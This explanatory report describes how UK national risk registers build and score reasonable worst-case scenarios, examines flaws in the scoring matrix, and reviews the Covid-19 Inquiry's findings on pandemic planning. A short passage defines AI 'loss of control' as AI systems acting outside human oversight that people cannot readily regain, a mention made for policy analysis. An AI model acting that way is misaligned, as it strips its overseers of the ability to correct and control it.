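# Reasonable worst-case scenarios in national risk registers and their handling of AI

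## What is a national risk register, and what is a reasonable worst case?

A national risk register is a government's list of the most serious emergencies the country could face, with a judgement of how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. A common list lets police forces, hospitals, councils and power companies prepare for the same emergencies. The UK Government has published a register since 2008. The latest edition, the *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026. Its entries include river flooding, pandemics, terrorist attacks and the failure of the electricity grid.

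For each risk, the register describes one severe but believable version of the event, which officials call the reasonable worst-case scenario. The likelihood and impact in the entry are for that version, not an average over all the ways the event could go.

### The classified assessment and its public version

The National Risk Register (NRR) is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), a classified document in which the UK government assesses the most serious risks to the country and its interests overseas. A House of Lords committee reported in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (December 2021) that the 2019 NSRA contained about 130 risks at two levels of classification, Official-Sensitive and Secret. Each risk had a scenario, scores for likelihood and impact, the capabilities needed for a response, and a description of the assessment's uncertainty.

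The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), a short companion for new readers, counts 95 entries in the 2026 NRR, made up of 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. The government withholds some material for reasons of national security or commercial confidentiality, and the guide acknowledges that certain highly sensitive areas have no published entry of their own. A risk missing from the NRR may therefore still be in the NSRA.

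The NSRA also does not aim to be complete. Internal Cabinet Office guidance, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), describes it as "pragmatically selective". To be included, a risk had to meet the legal definition of a civil emergency or otherwise seriously threaten national security. It also had to be credible within two years, which generally meant a chance of at least 1 in 100,000 in the coming year or, for attacks, good evidence that somebody had the intent and the means. Officials could leave out a risk if a more likely one would have much the same effects, so a missing risk may be one they thought possible but redundant for planning.

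That last rule makes sense only because of how the government uses the list. The government plans for common consequences, which are effects that many risks share, such as mass casualties or the loss of power. It builds general capabilities, such as national stockpiles and expert response teams, to deal with these effects whatever their cause. A hospital that loses its electricity needs a generator whether a storm or a hacker brought down the line. The scenarios are therefore a sample, and a good sample covers the kinds of harm that responders will have to handle.

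### From the 2004 Act to the 2026 register

The legal foundation is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Part 1 requires local bodies to assess the risk of emergencies, write plans and warn the public. Part 2 lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations in the most serious cases. Ministers did not use the Act in the Covid-19 pandemic, relying instead on public health law and a new statute. In 2026 the government invited views on how the Act should change.

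The Cabinet Office published the first public register, the *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2008), on 8 August 2008, as the government had promised in that year's National Security Strategy. It was meant for ordinary people as well as professionals. In the press release for the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register* (2008), officials wrote that they wanted individuals and organisations to think about their own preparedness.

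In 2010 the government widened its existing classified National Risk Assessment into the first National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), extending the horizon to 20 years and adding events overseas. The UK Government's *Fact Sheet 2* describes how the NSRA sorted risks into three tiers by likelihood and impact. The top tier consisted of terrorism, hostile cyber attacks and large-scale cyber crime, an international military crisis, and a major accident or natural hazard such as severe coastal flooding or an influenza pandemic. The ranking informed that year's review of defence and security, but risks in a higher tier did not automatically receive more money, because some capabilities cost more than others and some already had ample funding.

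For fifteen years after its launch, the public register was only loosely tied to the classified one. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023) was the first edition to follow the structure, content and method of the NSRA directly. Earlier editions are therefore much weaker evidence of what the classified assessment contained. The government declassified more for the 2023 edition than ever before, after a review of the method that included outside challenge from the Royal Academy of Engineering. It also narrowed the audience to emergency planners, voluntary organisations, businesses and academics, and says it did not write the register for the general public, who get separate campaigns and advice.

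### Who writes the assessments and who uses them

Every risk has a lead government department, which assesses the risk and plans for it. This is the department with day-to-day responsibility for the subject, such as the Department of Health and Social Care for pandemics. Panels of outside and government experts then challenge the lead department's work.

The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government on behalf of the Prime Minister, runs the process. Its Civil Contingencies Secretariat did this work until September 2022, when the Cabinet Office split the unit in two. It merged the successors in 2025 as the COBR Directorate, named after the committee that ministers convene in a crisis. When the UK Parliament committee looked at the arrangement in 2021, the secretariat acted as a kind of referee and had no power to formally audit a department's preparations.

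The pandemic showed that, under this division of labour, a department can be responsible for a risk but lack the means to deal with it. If health officials want new health facilities at the border, for instance, they need the Home Office to act. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* concluded that the lead-department model is "fundamentally unsuited" to emergencies that engulf the whole of government, and recommended that the Cabinet Office take over preparation for them. The government has only partly followed this recommendation. In a June 2025 update on the Inquiry's recommendations, the government reported that the Cabinet Office and the lead departments had reworked the governance of each catastrophic risk together. But in the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report from July 2026, lead departments are still responsible for the risks.

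Much of the response to emergencies happens locally. Local resilience forums bring together the emergency services, councils, NHS bodies and agencies such as the Environment Agency. England has 38 of them and Wales has four, while Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own equivalents. The forums receive the Official-Sensitive version of the NSRA and use it to write community risk registers for their areas. For example, the Hillingdon Resilience Forum bases its *Hillingdon Multi-Agency Community Risk Register* on the London Risk Register, which is itself based on the nationally recognised risks. The Hillingdon entries are also reasonable worst cases, and the forum works out what each risk would mean for a single borough.

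Transport and utility companies have lighter legal duties under the 2004 Act, chiefly to cooperate and to share information. The NRR is also intended for operators of critical infrastructure and businesses of every size, which can use it to test their plans for staying open. However, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee found in *Are we ready?* (2026), published in November, that businesses "sit on the fringes" of resilience planning. It also criticised plans that deal with one emergency at a time, since several could happen together or trigger each other. The eight linked scenarios in the 2026 register partly address that criticism, but most entries still describe a single event.

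### What "reasonable worst case" means

The government defines a reasonable worst-case scenario as the "worst plausible manifestation of that particular risk (once highly unlikely variations have been discounted)". The older internal guidance called for departments to provide something "challenging yet plausible", supported by intelligence reports, data or historical precedent. Both definitions are meant to produce a scenario that is bad enough to stretch planners but close enough to the evidence that they will take it seriously and can afford to act on it.

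Most power cuts are short and local, but the NRR's reasonable worst case is a sudden failure of the whole national network, which would quickly cause water, sewage, fuel distribution and communications to fail too. The government rates this as unlikely but includes it because of what everyone else would have to do if it happened.

A reasonable worst case is a basis for planning, and the UK Government warned in the 2023 edition that the scenarios are "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen". The UK Health Security Agency repeats the warning in its *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which applies a similar method to health hazards alone. Events can turn out milder without the scenario having been wrong, and they can also be worse. The 2026 pandemic scenario assumes that half the population falls ill, but the government notes in its guide that the true share could be higher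 or lower, depending on the pathogen.

According to the internal guidance that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published, the NSRA gives every risk a worst case because it might otherwise compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another, which would be meaningless. This works only if every department means about the same thing by "reasonable", and no formula guarantees that. The UK Parliament committee called the scenario a subjective judgement, somewhere between the worst thing that could possibly happen and the most likely outcome, with a high level of uncertainty. Two careful officials could choose different scenarios for the same risk, especially one with little history.

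### Acute risks, chronic risks and the terms for AI

The method suits some kinds of risk better than others. An acute risk is a discrete event that may need an emergency response, such as a flood, a major fire or a cyber attack. A chronic risk is a continuing challenge that gradually weakens the economy, society or security, usually over years. Examples include climate change and antimicrobial resistance, in which drugs lose their ability to kill microbes.

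The NSRA used to cover both acute and chronic risks. Departments that owned a chronic problem such as modern slavery had to write its scenario as a rise or fall over a set period, which did not suit a tool built around events. The government removed chronic risks from the assessment behind the 2023 register, and in July 2025 it published a separate Chronic Risks Analysis (CRA) of 26 of them, including AI. At every update of the NSRA and the NRR, the owner of an acute risk must now give evidence of how chronic risks contribute to it.

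Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it covers change as the technology advances. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily regain it. This could happen suddenly or build up over years as people hand over more and more decisions to AI, so it does not fit neatly into either the acute or the chronic category. The AI risk register is an internal list that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology began, and it is separate from the NRR.

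### Worst cases and expected values

Economists usually handle uncertainty differently, by calculating an expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results.

Suppose a country faces a 1% chance, in a given year, of an event that would cost £10 billion, and a 99% chance of no loss. The expected loss is 0.01 × £10 billion, or £100 million, but the actual loss will be either nothing or £10 billion. Capacity to absorb £100 million would be unused in most years and a hundred times too small if the event happened. To cope with the event, the country needs capacity for £10 billion, which can include trained staff, standing contracts and the ability to borrow quickly, as well as cash reserves. A second risk, with a 50% chance of a £200 million loss, has the same expected loss but calls for very different preparations.

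The expected value is useful for deciding whether a precaution is worth its cost. Cost-benefit analysis compares the costs of a measure with its benefits, and weights uncertain benefits by their probability. If a safety programme costs £30 million a year and would halve the 1% chance of a £10 billion loss, its expected benefit is £50 million, which exceeds the cost. If the chance was really 0.2%, the expected benefit is only £10 million, which is less than the cost. The programme breaks even at an initial chance of 0.6%.

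The planner's figure is the same in all these cases, because coping with the event takes capacity for £10 billion whether its chance is 1% or 0.2%. The scenario can't determine how much of that capacity is worth paying for, and a cost-benefit calculation can do so only if someone can supply the probability.

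## How is a reasonable worst case written and scored?

Officials define a specific event before scoring it, because a word like "flooding" covers everything from a flooded cellar to a flooded city and can't be given a useful probability. Cabinet Office guidance from about 2016, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, gives the example of a flood affecting up to 360,000 properties for up to 14 days. A department can then estimate how likely such a flood is and how much harm it would do. A different description would produce different scores, so drafting the description matters at least as much as calculating the scores.

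### Choosing a risk and giving it an owner

For the 2019 NSRA, officials began by filtering the long risk registers that departments keep for themselves. A department that wanted to add a risk had to submit its reasons and evidence to a cross-government steering group. According to Cabinet Office guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the group considered whether the scenario had consequences that no other entry covered, whether it was much more likely than existing entries with similar consequences, and what difference it would make to contingency planning.

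The group kept a list of "risks under review" for scenarios that fell short. Some would not have stretched central government, some were too improbable, and some were too specific to score properly. Officials could also put a risk there because they had too little evidence to assess it. A new disease or technology may lack evidence only because it is new, so thin evidence does not mean the danger is low. Readers of the finished assessment can't tell whether officials left out a risk because they judged it remote or because they felt unable to judge it.

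Once a risk is included, its lead department drafts the scenario and assembles the scores, with help from departments that have expertise in particular kinds of harm. Under the 2016 guidance, the Department of Health led the scoring of disruption to health care for every risk, and the environment department led the scoring of environmental damage.

The UK government used to redo its whole risk assessment every two years, and the 2022 round drew on 25,000 pieces of data. By the time of the *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), officials had moved to a rolling process, reassessing a risk whenever the evidence changes. In the first batch of updates, for instance, they raised the likelihood score for disruption to global oil trade routes from 2 to 3 and rewrote the scenario for a cyber attack on the health service.

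### Drafting the scenario

The hardest drafting choice is how specific to be. In the guidance from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the Cabinet Office warned departments that "terrorism" is too broad to assess, while one type of explosive at one named site is too narrow to help with planning for anything else. It preferred "an explosive attack on a crowded place", which covers both a shopping centre and a busy street, because the casualties and rubble would be similar in both places.

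The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) describes how the agency drafts scenarios for health hazards. Analysts first list the drivers of a hazard, such as vaccine technology, people's behaviour and the way the disease spreads. They then assume how each driver would behave over the next five years if things went badly, and combine those assumptions into the scenario. This makes the judgement easier to challenge, since a critic can dispute one assumption at a time. The procedure doesn't settle how many drivers should go badly at once, and each additional driver that does makes the scenario less likely.

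Departments also have to decide whether the scenario includes the response. An internal pandemic entry published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) describes an "unmitigated" outbreak, so its scores are for a disease that nobody acts to contain. A department that instead assumes working flood barriers or a prompt evacuation will give an equally dangerous hazard a lower impact score. When the Cabinet Office commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering's *NSRA Methodology Review* (2023), it asked whether the NSRA should show scenarios both before and after mitigation. The Academy's later account of that work, *Building resilience*, recommends that departments state any mitigation they have assumed, because unstated mitigation makes the impact hard to interpret.

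The Cabinet Office also asked the Academy whether one scenario per risk was enough, and the Academy recommended a range of scenarios. The 2016 guidance had already required a milder, more likely version and a harsher, less likely one alongside each reasonable worst case, with a short paragraph on both. In the public register, the UK Government describes variations in the text and scores a variant separately only where the impacts or the planning would differ substantially. Coastal, river and surface water flooding are separate scenarios for this reason.

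### Estimating likelihood

The likelihood in an entry is the chance that the scenario happens at least once within a set period, which is two years for malicious risks and five years for all others. No real event will match the scenario exactly, so the percentage only makes sense as the chance of an event about that bad or worse. Officials convert the percentage into a score from 1 to 5. The 2025 register's likelihood bands and its three published examples of impact bands are as follows.

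| Score | Likelihood | Impact label | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | Catastrophic | over 1,000 | over 2,000 | tens of billions |

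For accidents and natural hazards, departments estimate the percentage from historical data, models and expert opinion. This works well for floods because they are frequent. The Royal Academy of Engineering pointed out that it works much less well for influenza pandemics, which have few precedents. It also noted that past frequencies are misleading when the climate is changing.

Analysts assess malicious risks differently because an attack depends on somebody's decision. They consider the attacker's intent and capability and the target's vulnerability. According to the 2016 guidance, the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre agreed the scores for intent and capability, a separate centre did so for cyber risks, and the agency then responsible for protecting infrastructure usually agreed the score for vulnerability. The result was a "plausibility" rating, but in the 2022 assessment officials combined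 the three judgements into a single percentage so that they could plot attacks and accidents on the same chart.

The UK Government describes this step as balancing intent against capability and vulnerability, and gives no formula. One way to picture it is to multiply three probabilities. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a hostile group will want to attack a water company within two years, a 40% chance that a group with that aim can get into the company's systems, and a 50% chance that the defences then fail. The result is 10%, which scores 4. Real judgements are harder to separate, because attackers tend to be keener to attack when they think they can succeed.

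Officials turn these judgements into scores using the intelligence profession's yardstick, a standard vocabulary in which each phrase stands for a range of probabilities. The lowest phrase, "remote chance", means anything from 0 to 5%. That range covers scores 1, 2 and 3, so analysts have to distinguish between rare attacks for which the yardstick has no separate phrases. At the top, five phrases from "unlikely" to "almost certain" all translate into a score of 5.

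### Two years against five

The two time periods make scores on the common scale harder to compare, although the government presents the scale as allowing "like-for like comparison between risks". A malicious risk with a 15% chance over two years scores 4. The chance of no attack in those two years is 85%. If the attack is equally likely at every moment, the chance of no attack in five years, which is two and a half times as long, is 0.85 to the power 2.5, or about 67%. That leaves a 33% chance of at least one attack, which scores 5.

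An accident that happened at the same rate would therefore appear one column to the right of the attack. The same shift applies to every malicious risk with a two-year chance between about 11% and 25%, and those between about 2% and 5% would move from 3 to 4. Anyone who compares the columns directly will tend to underrate attacks.

The period is shorter for malicious threats because they can change much more quickly than other risks, as the UK Government explains in its guide to the 2026 register. If a group's intentions may be quite different in three years, a constant rate can't be assumed, and a five-year figure would be mostly guesswork. The conversion is therefore useful as a check on how to read the chart, but it is a poor way to forecast attacks.

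The same issue affects comparisons over time. In the 2019 assessment, officials estimated likelihood over a single year, with the same band boundaries as today. A hazard with a steady 6% annual chance scored 4. Its chance over five years is about 27%, so it now scores 5 although the hazard has not changed.

### Scoring impact

Departments score the harm in seven dimensions:

- human welfare, including deaths, injuries, illness and evacuation
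- behaviour, including public outrage and changes in what people do
- essential services, such as transport, health care, energy, water and food
- the economy
- the environment
- security, including the police, armed forces and borders
- international relations and order

Most dimensions contain several indicators. Under the 2019 guidance, the department entered its estimates in a spreadsheet, and each indicator got a score from 0 to 5 for the scope, scale and duration of the harm. After Covid-19, the government added an indicator for its own ability to deliver services.

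A scenario can rank as catastrophic without a large death toll. The Royal Academy of Engineering reproduced a wider set of indicators from the 2020 register. At the top level, these included a national loss of electricity for any length of time, the evacuation of 100,000 people over three days, and a lack of health and care services for 40% of the population for 30 days. These indicators illustrated severity, and a risk did not have to meet all of them.

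Placing different harms on one scale also implies an exchange rate between them. The top band begins just above 1,000 deaths or at about £10 billion, which is roughly £10 million per death. The second band begins at 9 deaths or £10 million, which is about £1.1 million per death. The rate rises because the economic threshold increases tenfold from one band to the next, while the threshold for deaths increases about fivefold. I doubt anybody intended this as a valuation of life, but it affects which risks get the same score.

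The last step is to combine the scores for each dimension into one number, but public descriptions of the method are vague. In the 2023 register, the UK Government says only that officials combine the scores. In the 2026 guide, it describes impact as "driven by the most severe consequences" across the dimensions, which suggests that the worst scores count most. UKHSA averages its scores. A scenario that scores 5 for human welfare and 2 for each of the other six dimensions has an average of 2.4 and a maximum of 5, so the choice of rule could make it limited or catastrophic.

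A Cabinet Office witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) quotes the UK's 2009 risk assessment, in which the scoring rules gave pandemic influenza an overall 4. Influenza had scored 0 for communications, evacuation and the environment, although its effects in other areas were "off the scale". Officials and experts overrode the rules and gave it a 5, and recorded that they had made no such exception for any other hazard. I think they were right, but it meant that the score for the most serious risk in the assessment came from a decision outside the scoring system.

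### Expert challenge and confidence

The expert panels then review the draft for missing evidence, uncertain estimates and impact scores that don't match those of similar risks. For the 2019 assessment, the Cabinet Office had standing groups on subjects such as cyber attacks, natural hazards, economics and behavioural science. Under the 2016 guidance, a department could reject a panel's recommendation if it gave a clear rationale, so the department that owned the risk had the final say on its description.

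Each likelihood and impact score also gets a confidence rating, which depends on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis and outside events that could change the assessment. In the individual entries, lines extending from the plotted dot show the uncertainty. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the 2026 entry for a digital outage ranges from 1% to above 25% in likelihood and from moderate to catastrophic in impact. That range covers nine of the chart's 25 cells.

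### Reading the matrix

The chart is a five-by-five matrix, with likelihood along the bottom and impact up the side. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the quantity. A risk that scores 3 for likelihood is about five times as likely as one that scores 2.

This lets officials fit very different risks on one page, but it can give the same scores to risks that differ greatly. For example, in the cell for a 5–25% likelihood and a moderate impact, measured by deaths alone, a risk at the bottom corner has a 5% chance of 41 deaths, or about 2 expected deaths (0.05 × 41). A risk at the top corner has a 25% chance of 200 deaths, or 50 expected deaths, roughly 25 times as many. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the 2026 register's new scenario for a cyber attack on data infrastructure falls in this cell, with up to 200 deaths.

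The matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. A 5% chance of 200 deaths gives 10 expected deaths, about five times as many as the 5% chance of 41 deaths. But 5% is the boundary between two columns, so officials could reasonably put the 200-death risk in the lower-likelihood column and the 41-death risk in the higher one, which would rank the 41-death risk above the other.

The argument for wide bands is that many of these estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of five, so a finer scale would suggest a precision that nobody has. I find this persuasive for rare risks, but less so for floods and storms, where the data would support more detail. It also doesn't justify reading much into a difference of one cell.

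Two further features make the published matrix harder to read than the individual entries. The summary version has no uncertainty lines, so the digital outage appears as a number in a single cell. Officials also group some risks and plot their average scores to protect sensitive information. In 2025 the likelihood score for conventional attacks on infrastructure fell from 4 to 3, but that score averages several scenarios, so an outside reader cannot tell which became less likely.

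The matrix also cannot show combinations of risks. The 2019 guidance distinguished linked risks, where one event causes another or both have the same cause, from compound risks, where one event makes an unrelated one more damaging. Departments had to describe both kinds in the text but scored only single events.

### From scores to planning assumptions

Officials use the matrix mainly to decide what sort of plan a risk needs. The 2019 guidance from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry used a colour scheme from green to red. Risks in the red area were likely to need their own plan, while planners could cover risks of limited or moderate impact by preparing for common consequences. For severe but less likely risks, the guidance left the choice to judgement. In the foreword to the Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019), Madeleine Alessandri, then Deputy National Security Adviser,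 and Patrick Vallance, then Government Chief Scientific Adviser, asked readers to focus on the planning that results from the risks rather than on their positions on the matrix. This is sensible, but a risk's position also helped determine what planning it got.

The Cabinet Office designed the impact indicators to correspond broadly to its planning assumptions. A planning assumption is the amount of a consequence that responders should prepare for, such as a number of deaths or of people needing shelter. Because every department fills in the same indicators, officials can compare one kind of harm across many risks and consider how much capacity would cope with most of them.

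A planning assumption can be well below the reasonable worst case. The 2013 assessment put the reasonable worst case for pandemic influenza at around 750,000 deaths, but according to the witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, officials advised local planners to prepare for up to 300,000 over 15 weeks. They also scaled this number to local populations, advising a local resilience forum covering 700,000 people to consider planning for about 3,000 additional deaths. Other assumptions estimate the workload a scenario would create. For a disease like SARS, planners were to expect 10 possible cases and 100 contacts to follow up for every confirmed case.

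Somebody has to decide how much of the worst case to prepare for, because the likelihood and impact scores do not determine it. The Royal Academy of Engineering argued that these decisions should depend mainly on impact and preparedness, and less on likelihood. This would keep planners from neglecting severe risks because of an unreliable probability estimate, but it would also give them less basis for setting priorities when they cannot prepare for everything.

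### How unlikely is too unlikely?

The definition of a reasonable worst case excludes "highly unlikely variations", but it is hard to find out what that means. On the intelligence yardstick in the register, "highly unlikely" is a chance of 5–25%. This can't be the intended meaning, because excluding scenarios that unlikely would remove most of the matrix. The UK Government calls a total failure of the electricity network "highly unlikely" in the 2026 guide, but includes it anyway.

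The closest thing to a numerical limit is the 2019 threshold for entry to the assessment, a 1 in 100,000 chance in a year. The 2016 threshold, 1 in 20,000 over five years, is almost exactly the same annual rate. In one line of the 2019 guidance, the limit is misprinted as 0.00001% (1 in 10 million) instead of 0.001%. A department that relied on that figure would have admitted scenarios up to a hundred times less likely than the threshold allows.

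Very little evidence could show whether a risk is above or below this threshold. A hundred years of records without an event are compatible with an annual chance of up to about 3%, which is 3,000 times the threshold. Estimates for risks without a long history have to come from models and opinion.

The threshold is also only a minimum. A scenario may be as rare as 1 in 100,000, but the guidance did not require departments to go that far, and they could choose a milder and more likely version. An invented hazard shows how much this can matter. Suppose its possible outcomes over five years are:

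- a 17.6% chance of an event that kills 10 people
- a 2% chance of one that kills 150
- a 0.4% chance of one that kills 10,000

Two departments could both follow the definition and score the same risk differently. One might treat the 10,000 deaths as a highly unlikely variation and write its scenario around 150 deaths. The chance of an event at least that bad is 2.4%, so the risk would score 3 for likelihood and 3 for impact. The other might consider a 0.4% chance well within reason, since it is about 80 times the threshold for entry, and write its scenario around 10,000 deaths. The risk would then score 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact.

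The expected number of deaths is about 45, and 40 of those come from the rarest outcome. The first department's scenario would therefore omit nearly nine-tenths of the expected harm. The second department's scenario would include it, but a planner who read only that scenario would learn nothing about the small events that happen most often. The Royal Academy of Engineering similarly warned that a single scenario can mask cumulative risk, because a risk may have many variations with very different likelihoods and impacts. Describing the variations in words helps planners but doesn't change where the risk is plotted.

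### Above a thousand deaths

The top band of the impact scale has no upper limit. The lower bands for deaths end at 8, 40, 200 and 1,000, each five times the one before, and everything larger scores 5. If the scale had continued in the same steps, a score of 5 would have ended at 5,000 deaths, 6 at 25,000, 7 at 125,000 and 8 at 625,000. The influenza scenario with 750,000 deaths would have scored 9, and an event that killed five million people would have scored 10.

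The open-ended top score for likelihood causes little distortion, because a probability can't exceed 100%. Two risks that both score 5 for likelihood differ by a factor of four at most, whereas two that both score 5 for impact can differ by a factor of thousands.

In the 2026 guide's matrix, for example, a pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill is in the same cell as a failure of water infrastructure, with a 5–25% likelihood and a catastrophic impact. Officials raised the water risk to a 5 after finding that it would affect essential services much more than they had thought. Both may well deserve the top score, but the matrix doesn't show which would be worse, or by how much.

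Catastrophic risks then differ only in their likelihood scores. A 3% chance of 1,500 deaths scores 3 for likelihood, and a 0.5% chance of a million deaths scores 2. The first appears more serious, although it has 45 expected deaths and the second has 5,000. Planners who read the full entries would notice the difference, because the scenario text describes the scale of the harm, but ministers who look only at the matrix would not. The problem is greatest for risks that could kill millions of people in the worst case, as some people fear AI could.

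UKHSA starts its top band at 5,001 deaths, one step above the national register's, so an outbreak that killed 3,000 people would score 5 for deaths in the register and 4 in the health assessment. More bands would be easy to define, but departments would then have to say whether their worst case was nearer to ten thousand deaths or a million, and they may have no good way to tell for risks that have never happened.

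## How well has the method worked for risks that came about?

Past emergencies can show whether officials listed the right kind of event, and whether preparing for their version of it left the country better able to cope. A mild outcome does not prove a reasonable worst case wrong, because the scenario is not a forecast.

The register covers the more common emergencies well. In its July 2026 progress report, the Cabinet Office listed the incidents that had needed a cross-government response over the previous year, including heatwaves, three winter storms, two terrorist attacks and an outbreak of hantavirus on the ship MV Hondius. The register has an entry for each of those hazards. But most of the incidents were far smaller than the worst cases, so they are a weak test of how the method handles extremes, and Covid-19 was a much harder one.

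### Two disease scenarios with a gap between them

From 2005 until just before Covid-19, officials ranked pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency facing the UK. A separate entry covered emerging infectious diseases other than flu. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry into Covid-19, lists the reasonable worst case for each from three pre-pandemic assessments.

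| Assessment | Flu pandemic: deaths | Flu pandemic: people ill | Emerging disease: deaths | Emerging disease: other casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

Covid-19 was an emerging disease on the scale of a flu pandemic. By May 2023, about 227,000 people in the UK had died with it recorded on their death certificates. That is more than 1,100 times the 200 deaths in the 2019 scenario for emerging diseases, and a little over a quarter of the 820,000 in the flu scenario.

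The flu scenario's figure of 820,000 deaths assumes that nobody acts to contain the disease, whereas the real toll from Covid-19 came after lockdowns and vaccines, so the two are not directly comparable. In March 2020, modellers at Imperial College London estimated that an unchecked Covid-19 epidemic would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain. On that estimate, officials had not underestimated how bad a pandemic could be.

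Planners made the wrong assumptions about controlling an outbreak. They left countermeasures out of the flu scenario because the effect would depend on the virus. In the 2019 scenario for emerging diseases, they assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. The assessment therefore contained an enormous epidemic with no countermeasures and a small one that health officials quickly stopped, and neither gave anybody a reason to build testing, tracing and isolation on a national scale.

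Planners preparing for a disease like SARS expected to follow up 100 contacts for every confirmed case, so an outbreak of 2,000 cases would mean 200,000 contacts. On some days in January 2021, UK laboratories confirmed more than 60,000 cases of Covid-19. At the same ratio, a single day's cases would have produced about six million contacts, roughly 30 times the total for the 2,000-case outbreak.

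The small scenario came from the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003. In February 2013 the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens advised the health department that another event like it was "likely", but that it could not estimate likelihood or impact beyond that. The department then based its worst case on SARS alone, although the committee had not ruled out a larger outbreak. Hallett called relying only on SARS a significant error.

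The likelihood figure for flu also didn't match the severity of the scenario. When Matt Hancock became Health Secretary in 2018, officials told him in a first-day briefing that the chance of a flu pandemic was 3% a year, based on three in the twentieth century, and that the reasonable worst case was 750,000 deaths. The 3% is the rate for pandemics of any severity, and even the worst of those three, in 1918, killed only about 228,000 people in Britain. The chance of a pandemic as bad as the scenario was presumably well below 3%. A minister who multiplied the two figures would have got 22,500 expected deaths a year, which is probably much too high for flu, and would still have had no estimate for pandemics of other diseases.

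### What the Covid-19 Inquiry found

Hallett identified five flaws in the assessments. Officials relied on a single pandemic scenario, planned for the effects of disease instead of preventing its spread, and paid too little attention to how one emergency sets off others. They also neglected long-term ill health and vulnerability, and did not link their assessments closely enough to a strategy for dealing with the risks.

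Several government bodies argued before the Inquiry that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. Hallett rejected this because SARS and MERS had already shown what related coronaviruses could do. The "Russian flu" of 1889 to 1894, which killed 132,000 people in the UK, may be an older precedent, since Hallett's table of past pandemics lists its cause as either influenza or a coronavirus.

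The criticism of officials is that they treated the most likely pandemic as representative of all the others. This problem is easier to see now than it was in 2019. Experts throughout the Western world had advised that flu was the greatest large-scale health threat, and Hallett accepts that it is still the greatest pandemic risk.

The witnesses mostly agreed about prevention. Hancock called the assumption that nobody could stop a pandemic a failure of "doctrine", and his predecessor Jeremy Hunt agreed. Christopher Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England, "half" agreed, because he thought a country also needs a practical plan for when everything else has failed. The epidemiologist John Edmunds traced the failure to the scenario itself, which was largely unmitigated. The department was asked to describe what an unchecked pandemic would do, and planners then prepared for that outcome.

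In October 2013 Mark Walport, then Government Chief Scientific Adviser, wrote to warn the Prime Minister that departments used the assessment fairly well for handling emergencies and clearing up afterwards, but only "variably" for prevention. He raised the problem twice more in 2014, and told the Inquiry he had been "beginning to sound like a broken record". In March 2017 the board overseeing the next assessment agreed that it would be "admirable" for it to support decisions about prevention, provided this did not make the document less agile.

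The same thing happened with connected risks. Patrick Vallance, Walport's successor, wrote to the head of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, Katharine Hammond, in July 2019 that the method did not capture them well enough. Hammond agreed to explore it, and the pandemic arrived about six months later. In April 2022 a government board noted that lockdown partly accounted for a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020, and that the assessments had not fully analysed the risks of such measures.

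Because assessment and planning were only weakly linked, risk assessments could cite a plan that may never have existed. Between 2008 and 2019, successive assessments stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry repeatedly asked for the plan, but the government never provided it. The Inquiry received only interim plans by two health agencies, from 2003 and 2014, and Hallett was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed. Readers of the assessments could have thought that the country was ready for a disease like Covid-19.

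The devolved governments mostly copied the UK's work, along with its flaws. Scottish officials replaced the UK population figures with Scottish ones, without properly analysing how Scotland's population differed. Wales had no national risk register, and Northern Ireland did not update its assessment between 2013 and January 2020. Population differences matter for the number of deaths as well as for fairness, because the same virus does more harm in a population with more heart disease, diabetes and poverty.

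Reasonable worst cases are only partly to blame for these failures. A government could neglect vulnerable people, or fail to write a plan, under any method of assessing risk. The reliance on one pandemic scenario and the neglect of prevention are more closely tied to the method, because using a single unmitigated scenario encourages both.

Even a better scenario might not have been enough. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, a news report on the Inquiry's second set of findings, all four UK governments knew early in 2020 of a reasonable worst case for Covid itself, in which up to 80% of the population caught the virus. Hallett still described February 2020 as a "lost month", in part because ministers had relied on misleading assurances that the country was well prepared.

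### Swine flu and volcanic ash

The 2009 swine flu pandemic killed far fewer people in the UK than the government's worst cases. The first public register, published a year earlier, had given a range of 50,000 to 750,000 deaths for a flu pandemic. In July 2009, with the virus already spreading, the government published a worst case of 65,000. Officials cut this to 19,000 in September and 1,000 in October as better data came in, and the UK recorded 457 deaths.

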